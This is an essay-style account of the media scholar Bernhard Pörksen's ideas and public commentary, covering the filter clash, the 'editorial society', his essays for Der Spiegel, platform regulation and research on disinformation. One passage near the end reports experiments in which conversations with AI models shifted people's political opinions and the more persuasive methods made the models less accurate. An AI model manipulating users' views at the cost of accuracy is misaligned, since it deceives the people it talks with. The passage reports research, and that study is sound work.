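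Pörksen divides the consequences of indiscreet media into five crises, called truth, discourse, authority, cosiness and reputation in the English edition. The crisis of truth is a general suspicion of manipulation. In the Lisa case, both sides were suspicious. Demonstrators believed the police were lying, and several media outlets hinted that relatives who spoke at rallies might be actors, which nobody could confirm. The crisis of discourse follows from the weakening of journalists' role as gatekeepers. They used to stop many rumours by ignoring them, but in the Lisa case ignoring the rumour looked like proof of a cover-up.

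Authority suffers because people in power are almost always visible. In 2012 Mitt Romney, then running for US president, spoke dismissively of almost half the electorate at a private dinner for donors. A hidden camera recorded the remark, and the voters he was talking about heard it. Leaders have always talked differently in private, and their standing partly depended on the public not hearing them. The crisis of reputation returns to the idea of the unleashed scandal, in which a private person like Wang can be shamed worldwide.

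Pörksen thinks "cosiness", the comfort of living among people who see things as one does, is disappearing, partly because an industry makes money from disturbing it. *Die Erregungsindustrie der Viral-Plattformen* (Pörksen, 2016) explains how sites such as BuzzFeed and Heftig do this. Henri Nannen, the founder of the magazine *Stern*, used to picture his mother-in-law as the typical reader. Online publishers don't need to imagine one, because software measures who reads which article and for how long. Editors who once chose what they thought people should know can now choose what is certain to get clicks, and stories that provoke strong feelings get clicks. Pörksen also saw signs of a backlash, such as Twitter accounts that revealed what teasing headlines withheld so that nobody had to click.

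### Filter clash or filter bubble?

The chapter on cosiness contains Pörksen's most original claim. In 2011, the American activist Eli Pariser popularised the idea of the "filter bubble". He feared that search engines and social networks would learn each user's tastes, show more of the same and drop everything else. He also worried that users cannot see what the software leaves out. In one of his examples, two friends searched for "BP" during the company's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico; one got news about the spill and the other got investment advice. Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, recounts how people have since blamed such bubbles for Brexit and the election of Donald Trump. Börnchen and Pause (2025), in *Empfehlungsalgorithmen beobachten*, consider it a common mistake to think of recommendation systems as entirely hidden, though they agree that these mostly work in the background.

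Pörksen argues that like-minded groups online cannot stay isolated, though he grants that people look for confirmation and that the internet makes it easy to find. Members also have colleagues, cousins and old schoolfriends, and in a dense network a few loose acquaintances are enough to connect two otherwise separate circles. One shared link exposes a group to the other side's opinion, usually without the context that made sense of it. Opposed worldviews therefore collide all the time, which Pörksen calls the filter clash, and he thinks people are irritable because they see too much of each other. The youth magazine fluter describes the filter clash as a collision between views of reality that would not have met before. Toader (2025), in *Book Review Digital Fever*, finds the same idea in Pörksen's phrase "integrative confrontation", which he contrasts with an older order where different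 audiences received different information.

Research largely supports him against Pariser. During the 2020 American election, a team led by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan worked with Meta, Facebook's owner, to find out what Facebook users saw. For the median user, about half of all posts came from like-minded sources and about 15% from sources on the other side, with the rest in between. That is lopsided, but not a sealed bubble. The team then cut like-minded posts by about a third for more than 23,000 volunteers over three months. If bubbles were driving people apart, this should have changed the volunteers' political opinions and their feelings about the other party, but it had no measurable effect on either.

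However, the same experiment is awkward for Pörksen, because volunteers who saw fewer posts from their own side also saw less uncivil language. If the clash with strangers were the main source of irritation, we would expect the opposite. Many people apparently encounter their opponents second-hand, through furious posts by friends who quote the worst thing an opponent has said, so the clash does happen in a way, but inside their own group.

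A newer experiment on X fits this reading. In a study published in *Science* in November 2025, a team led by the computer scientist Tiziano Piccardi reordered the feeds of about 1,250 Americans for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Some participants saw fewer posts that expressed hatred of the other party or contempt for democracy, and others saw more. Feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale in the first group and cooled by about as much in the second. So hostile posts do make people more hostile, as Pörksen assumes, though ten days could hardly show how far the effect goes.

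Pörksen overstates his case when he calls emotional isolation an illusion in the digital age. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of 48 countries and territories, 40% of respondents said they sometimes or often avoid the news. They may well hear about a scandal at work, but they do not constantly encounter conflicting views. The filter clash probably best describes the experience of journalists, politicians and heavy social media users, who are also the most likely to write about it.

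People can also meet another view without taking it seriously. The demonstrators who shouted Lisa's name knew what the police had said, but they had decided beforehand that the police were lying, so each denial confirmed their belief. Some researchers reserve the term "echo chamber" for this situation, in which a group hears outsiders but has learned to distrust them. Pörksen's argument refutes the idea of the filter bubble but not that of the echo chamber, which is harder to cure because more information does not help.

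### The fifth power and the editorial society

Journalists like to call the press the fourth power, after parliament, government and the courts. Pörksen (2021), in *Die große Gereiztheit*, adds a fifth, "the networked many", which included the GuttenPlag volunteers and the people who hunted Wang. He calls such groups "connectives", whose members act together online without joining an organisation or giving up their separate motives. In a comment for the publisher of *Digital Fever*, the journalism professor Jay Rosen stresses that such people can also organise to discredit the work of reporters.

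"Power" is a slightly misleading word here, because Wang's parents had nobody to complain to, whereas a court has rules of procedure and a newspaper has an editor who answers for it. Pörksen acknowledges this gap in the preface to the 2021 paperback, where he writes that people have become powerful in media terms without yet having the media maturity (*Medienmündigkeit*) to use that power responsibly. The German *mündig* also describes someone who is legally of age, and Kant used the opposite noun, *Unmündigkeit*, when he defined enlightenment as leaving behind self-imposed immaturity.

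Pörksen bases his idea of this maturity on the working rules of journalism. Good reporters look for a second source, hear the other side and ask whether a story matters before they run it. He believes these rules contain an ethics for everyone, now that everyone can publish, so everyone in his "editorial society" would learn them. In the Lisa case, a user who followed them would have waited for the police before sharing the story and wondered what the television channel stood to gain.

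But the rules are harder to apply than they look. People who believed the story could point to three sources: a tearful cousin, a Berlin correspondent and an amateur video of young foreigners boasting about a rape. They would have had to know that the cousin might not be a cousin, that the correspondent worked for a channel with a political interest and that the video had been online since 2009. The two-source rule protects only people who can tell whether their sources are independent, and professionals have the colleagues, archives and time to check.

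Pörksen's first proposal is therefore a school subject that combines ethics, social psychology, media studies and computer science. Pupils would analyse media power as well as practise using media. He had already complained in 2013 that media competence courses tended to teach PowerPoint, even though a ten-year-old with a phone can humiliate a classmate in front of a worldwide audience.

Critics have praised this educational vision but also called it naive. They have a point that it would be slow, because each of Germany's sixteen states sets its own curriculum and today's pupils will be a minority of voters for decades. It is less clear that teaching would fail. A team led by the political scientist Andrew Guess showed American adults a short list of tips for spotting false news, and the gap between their trust in mainstream headlines and in false ones grew by about a quarter. Part of the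 effect remained weeks later. The same approach failed in a sample from rural northern India. It is therefore reasonable to hope that a good school subject would help somewhat, though recognising a false headline in a survey is easier than showing restraint when angry.

Pörksen has conceded much of this. At the end of the 2013 essay he calls a sudden collective feeling for relevance "unrealistic, certainly", but says that one may still dream. In the book he speaks of a "concrete utopia", a distant goal that helps people decide which next steps are worth taking. In the paperback he adds that the future is open and that imagining how historians might look back on the present helps clarify what is needed now. This is an adequate defence of having an ideal, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that democracy cannot survive without media maturity. If that claim is true, a goal that may never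 be reached offers little reassurance, and measures that work on immature users become more urgent.

His second proposal is that journalists explain how they choose and check their stories, admit mistakes and keep talking with the public. This suits readers who are annoyed but open to persuasion. However, it takes staff time that many newsrooms cannot spare, and anyone convinced that the press takes orders from the government will see an explanation as part of the deception.

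The third proposal is the platform council, which would discuss and make public how a platform moderates and ranks content and how it deals with political advertising and disinformation. The nearest German model is the Press Council, which hears complaints about newspapers and can issue public reprimands. A platform council would publish its findings on the platform itself. It could also take up complaints and press the platform to correct bad decisions, such as the removal of a lawful post. Pörksen wants it to do this without restricting free expression.

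Wang's family might have been able to complain to such a council, but it would probably have been too slow to help them, since the hunt took hours and a hearing takes weeks. It could examine only a tiny fraction of the posts on a large platform, and it would depend on the company for data about how the ranking works. Above all, it would have no power over the business model that Pörksen blames for the overheating, in which emotional posts hold users' attention and the companies sell that attention to advertisers. Public criticism may embarrass a company into changing a rule, but only the law could force it to change a profitable ranking system. The European Union has begun to use the law this way with its Digital Services Act.

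## Pörksen as a public commentator: the Spiegel essays, platform power, disinformation and AI

Pörksen writes for newspapers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, including *Die Zeit*, *Die Presse* in Vienna and the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. He usually starts from a current event and looks for the media mechanism behind it. Days after Donald Trump's first election victory, Pörksen (2016) asked in *Trump’s Triumph and the Responsibility of the Media* how a man who lied openly and ridiculed disabled people could win. He attributed the victory to widespread disenchantment with the media and to a culture in which people confirm each other's views.

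A few months later, Pörksen asked in *Die Zeit* whether postmodern thinkers, who had questioned the idea of a single truth, were to blame for Trump and Putin. He expanded the article into an essay on the "scandalisation" of postmodernism. He had a personal interest because constructivists like him face much the same accusation.

He is also a frequent guest on radio and at conferences. The Austrian broadcaster ORF included *Bernhard Pörksen, Medienwissenschaftler und Autor* (2026), a conversation with Birgit Dalheimer, in its summer repeats. He spoke on lessons from the information war at the Berlin internet conference re:publica in 2022, and recorded a short talk for the Los Angeles Review of Books on "the cult of short-termism" in the media. The television critic Hans Hoff thought he did not really fit into talk shows, where guests mainly defend positions.

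Journalists use Pörksen's terms. In Watching America's *We're Losing the Fight For Our Mind*, a columnist uses his "simple law of decontextualization" to explain why spectacular but trivial news about Trump crowds out worse news that is cautiously worded, and admits to falling for the spectacular news too. In 2024 *Der Spiegel*'s editor-in-chief, Dirk Kurbjuweit, called Pörksen "likely the best-known observer and critic of the media in Germany" and gave him space to criticise the magazine itself.

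### A critic in the magazine's own pages

According to the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *In Germany, a ‘public media critic’ tackles Trump and ‘epistemological Switzerland’* (2024), Pörksen could use *Der Spiegel*'s archive and question its staff, and Kurbjuweit promised to print his judgments unedited, "even if it hurts". *Der Spiegel* neither employed nor paid him.

American newspapers used to have a similar post, the public editor or ombudsman. *The New York Times* introduced one in 2003, after its reporter Jayson Blair had invented and copied stories, and abolished it in 2017. *Der Spiegel* had a comparable scandal at the end of 2018, when fabrications by its star reporter Claas Relotius came to light. A public editor regularly answers readers' complaints about particular articles, whereas Pörksen wrote an occasional essay on how the magazine handled a whole subject. The American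 press critic Jay Rosen, who knows Pörksen and influenced him, told CJR that this was a "worthy experiment" because nobody had imagined the ombudsman as an academic outsider.

The editors first asked him to review their coverage of the Covid pandemic. He had trouble finding factual errors and decided to examine the "grammar" and "rhetorical routines" of journalism instead. He wanted to know, for instance, whether a reporter can remain a neutral note-taker while democracy and the climate are in danger. These are worthwhile questions, but the change of plan left readers without a detailed review by someone with full access to the archive. Many Germans still argue about how the press covered the pandemic, and such a review would have been useful to them even if it had found few mistakes.

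### Trump, the "media monster"

In the first essay, published in September 2024, Pörksen found that *Der Spiegel* had treated Trump as a danger to democracy almost from the start, and more clearly than many American newsrooms had. He also found that it had largely avoided false balance and had not asked psychologists to diagnose Trump from a distance. He called the work of its US correspondents "refreshingly undogmatic".

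Pörksen objected that *Der Spiegel*'s pictures too often made Trump look virile and triumphant, and that the magazine was too easily drawn to his provocations. Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon had recommended producing so much outrage that reporters could not keep up, and Pörksen thought the magazine had not found a defence against this tactic.

His main example was the photograph of Trump after the assassination attempt in July 2024, with blood on his face and his fist in the air. Pörksen saw it as an "intuitive cooperation" between Trump and the photographer. That is unfair to the photographer, who had seconds to react to a shooting and would have failed at his job if he had looked away. The criticism applies better to editors, who had days to decide how often to print the picture and how large.

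Magazine covers can magnify Trump even when they attack him. Klumpp's dissertation on magazine covers includes a study of Trump as a personified catastrophe. After the 2016 election, *Der Spiegel* showed his head as a comet racing towards the Earth, an unflattering image that still made him the largest object in the sky.

The magazine had tried to rein in Trump with tough reporting. Pörksen concluded that such attempts always fail, because attention has become valuable in itself and even scathing coverage gives Trump more of it.

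There is good evidence that Trump gets attention cheaply and can steer it. In *US Media Fails in Its Coverage of the Election*, Guimarães (2024) cites an estimate by the firm mediaQuant that his poorly funded campaign had received free exposure worth $2 billion by March 2016. A team led by the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky later compared Trump's tweets with coverage by *The New York Times* and ABC News of the Mueller investigation into Russian interference. When the coverage increased, Trump tweeted more about other topics, such as jobs and immigration, and coverage of the investigation then declined.

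It is much less clear that attention wins votes for Trump. The political scientist Thomas Patterson classified 77% of the coverage of Trump in the 2016 general election campaign as negative, and Trump won. In 2020 he had the attention a president gets, and he lost. The claim that the monster "always wins" is true only if winning means being talked about.

Pörksen also wrote that "there is no avoiding it", but Wittich (2022), in *Es geht auch ohne ihn*, pointed out that the big American television networks had managed to ignore Trump since he left office, and recommended that German editors do the same. Ignoring a former president was easier than ignoring a sitting one would be, and it did not prevent Trump's return.

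The sociologist Nassehi (2018) had described a similar trap in Germany, in which a far-right politician gets what he wants whether or not people respond to his insults. Nassehi adds that such politicians escalate slowly, so the public gets used to the usual rebuttals and learns less from them each time. Editors cannot escape this trap by choosing between silence and outrage, but they still decide how much space a remark gets, which picture goes with it, and whether it displaces a report on what the politician has done. Pörksen's complaint about the pictures assumes that such decisions matter.

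### Climate and the AfD

In December 2024 he wrote about the magazine's climate coverage in an essay called "Knowing Ignorance". He returned to the subject in April 2025, in his essay on the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). There he asked why journalists may argue with full force for democracy but not for the climate, and whether free elections are existentially more important than clean air.

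One answer is that a free press needs democracy to exist, so defending free elections is a condition of its work. Climate policy, however, involves choices on which voters may reasonably differ. Journalists can say without partisanship that people are heating the planet, but whether to build wind farms or nuclear reactors is a political decision. In *Kritische Distanz*, the science journalist Bojanowski accuses *Der Spiegel* of losing sight of this distinction. He jokes that the climate ministry needs no press office because it has the magazine, and complains that for years its website displayed a counter for the growth of green electricity but nothing similar for nuclear power or carbon capture. Pörksen's question could encourage more such coverage unless he also explains where climate reporting ends and campaigning for a particular technology begins.

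Pörksen's essays work more like literary criticism than quantitative research, and their value depends on how well he chooses his examples. A single reader can spot a habit in news coverage, but finding out how common it is requires counting. *Mapping Climate Change Coverage*, for example, used language models to analyse more than 50,000 articles from seven German newspapers.

In the AfD essay, Pörksen mostly praises *Der Spiegel*. *Benefits*, a blog post by the Dutch novelist Arnon Grunberg, reproduces long passages of the essay. Pörksen credits the magazine with revealing the party's donation scandals, its use of Russian and Chinese propaganda and its links to neo-Nazis. He also notes that nobody at the magazine calls all AfD supporters Nazis, and that its writers ask what calling a politician "fascist" would add to the analysis. Pörksen, who wrote a thesis on the enemy images of neo-Nazis,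 was checking whether journalists had created an enemy image of their own, and he finds no "facile demonization".

Diez, a former *Spiegel* writer, disagrees about the magazine's general tone. In *Ich war jahrelang beim Spiegel*, Diez wrote in November 2026 that it had been practising the politics of fear for decades. A few weeks earlier, its cover had called Ulrich Siegmund, the AfD's candidate in Saxony-Anhalt, the "most dangerous man in Germany". The cover appeared more than a year after Pörksen's essay, so it cannot refute his findings, and careful articles can appear behind a lurid cover. But it fits his argument about Trump fairly well, as a photograph shows Siegmund holding up the issue with his own face on the front.

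Pörksen recommends ignoring some of the AfD's provocative statements altogether. He calls this "de-thematization", a term from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tells "Elon Musk fans" that it is civilisation, not censorship. He admits that it is becoming a mere gesture, because the AfD now reaches its supporters through its own media. Grunberg agrees that it is largely ceremonial and adds that opposing the AfD will not be enough to keep it small.

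Pörksen thinks so too. He wants the parties of the centre to deal with migration resolutely and to form a coalition for reform, because a coalition that merely keeps the AfD out, he argues, has no plan for the country. This is a political opinion rather than media criticism. It is reasonable, but his access to the magazine's archive doesn't make it more authoritative.

### The readers

The last two essays were about journalism more generally. In September 2025 Pörksen wrote about four dilemmas of quality journalism. The final essay, on how *Der Spiegel* debates with its readers, appeared in English in January 2026 as "The Public Uprising".

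In the essay on the AfD, he had already explained why he wanted more debate. Serious journalism, he wrote, will not exist unless it is transparent and in dialogue with its readers. Advertising money is moving to technology companies while populists call reporters liars, so newspapers need loyal readers who pay. He therefore proposes a new pact with what Rosen called "the people formerly known as the audience".

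Rosen coined the phrase on a blog in 2006, when it seemed that cheap publishing tools would make the press more accountable. CJR's *Jay Rosen on the Digital Revolution That Wasn’t* (2025) looked back on where that hope went wrong. Pörksen knows that the networked public can be furious and crude as well as constructive, and he argues for dialogue more because newspapers need their readers than because he is optimistic about them.

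This also limits whom the dialogue can reach. People who pay for *Der Spiegel* already trust it to some extent, while those who think it publishes lies are unlikely to subscribe just to discuss it. Public broadcasters are better placed because nearly every household in Germany pays for them. In a study that the Leibniz Institute for Media Research (2026) presented in Berlin, researchers urged them to open online spaces for debate, and to moderate and structure them reliably. These spaces also cost money, but they at least let people who don't read *Der Spiegel* take part.

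Kurbjuweit had warned that the essays might hurt, but on the whole they hurt very little. Pörksen's most serious criticism, that the magazine could not tame Trump, applies to every other newsroom. He may simply have thought the magazine's work was good. Still, readers had to take the word of a critic whom the editor had chosen, and a promise to print the essays unedited does not remove that weakness.

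### The Charter of Digital Fundamental Rights

In November 2016 Pörksen was one of the initiators of a proposed Charter of Digital Fundamental Rights of the European Union. The initiators, who included politicians, journalists, lawyers and writers, offered the text as a starting point for binding European law.

By signing the Charter, Pörksen backed AI regulation six years before ChatGPT was released. Under the Charter's proposals, people affected by an important automated decision would be able to learn its criteria, have it reviewed and get a decision from a human being. Under a separate article on artificial intelligence, only humans would make ethical decisions, lawmakers would regulate AI wherever it affects fundamental rights, and a person or company would always be liable for what a self-learning machine does.

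Lawyers and internet activists objected mainly to the article on free speech. It banned censorship but also required the state and the platforms to prevent digital agitation, bullying and anything likely to seriously endanger a person's reputation. A platform can prevent a post only by checking it before anyone sees it, and a company that risks punishment will block too much. The wording was also far too broad. The GuttenPlag wiki, for example, rightly put Guttenberg's reputation in serious danger.

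The initiators gave way on this point in their revised version of 2018, which dropped the duty of prevention and tied the limits of free speech to the general laws. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 is similar. It requires large platforms to explain the main criteria by which they recommend content, much as the Charter had proposed for algorithms, but expressly rules out a general duty to monitor what users post.

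### Musk and *Compact*

Pörksen has supported regulation of the platforms ever since. In January 2021, after Twitter and Facebook had blocked Trump, he argued in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that the case showed why social networks needed rules. A handful of executives had decided whether a president could speak to his followers. Many people were relieved at the decision, but a different owner could decide otherwise.

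Elon Musk bought Twitter the following year, renamed it X and let Trump back on the platform. In late 2024, when Musk was about to become an adviser to Trump's new government, Pörksen warned on the television news programme *heute-journal* that Musk was a danger to democracy (von Gottberg, 2024, *Hatespeech in sozialen Netzwerken, Fakenews und Deepfakes*). In the AfD essay, Pörksen attacked the "deeply mendacious grassroots rhetoric" of "Big Tech oligarchs".

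After the election, Musk told the users of X that they were the media now, which sounds close to Pörksen's own idea of a "fifth power". Musk posts on X himself and also owns the system that determines which users anyone sees. Pörksen objects that a person in this position presents himself as one voice among many.

He is more cautious about bans. In July 2024 the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, banned the far-right magazine *Compact* as a threat to Jews, migrants and parliamentary democracy. Pörksen told CJR that he "detests" its conspiracy theories, but that this did not mean the state had to ban it. He thought the ministry had acted hastily and carried out the ban badly. By then a court had suspended the ban. In June 2025 the Federal Administrative Court lifted it for good, ruling that *Compact* had published unconstitutional material but that this did not define the magazine enough to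 justify closing it.

The judges therefore reached much the same conclusion as he had. His position also fits his advice to editors, because a newspaper that ignores an inhumane remark, unlike a state that closes a magazine, leaves the speaker free to publish it elsewhere.

### Disinformation and "digital puberty"

In a *Stuttgarter Zeitung* interview of 5 October 2026, "Medienforscher zieht im Interview düstere Bilanz", Pörksen says we are stuck in "digital puberty". He describes society as helpless and overwhelmed when faced with disinformation and powerful technology companies, and again recommends journalistic thinking as a way to media maturity. The image fits the legal sense of *mündig* (of age). Puberty normally ends by itself, so by saying society is stuck in it, Pörksen implies that waiting will not help.

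Research on disinformation suggests its effects are less dramatic. A team led by the political scientist Gregory Eady traced which American Twitter users had seen posts from a Russian propaganda operation before the 2016 election. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and the researchers found no measurable link between exposure and changes in people's opinions or voting. In the 2024 elections, deepfakes (realistic fake recordings made with AI) also did less damage than many had feared. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of political AI content and found no intention to deceive in half of them. Most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI.

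These studies cannot rule out effects that build up over years, such as a general distrust of everything one sees, and they mostly concern material that people scroll past, not chatbots that argue with them. In 2025, a team led by Kobi Hackenburg found in experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain that conversations with AI could shift political opinions. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

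The findings on Russian posts also don't weaken Pörksen's complaint about the companies, whose power over what people see does not depend on anyone believing a lie. But they are relevant to his remedy. If a small minority sees most of the disinformation, often by seeking it out, lessons in checking sources will mainly reach people who were in little danger. Platforms could do more about that minority by changing what they recommend to it.
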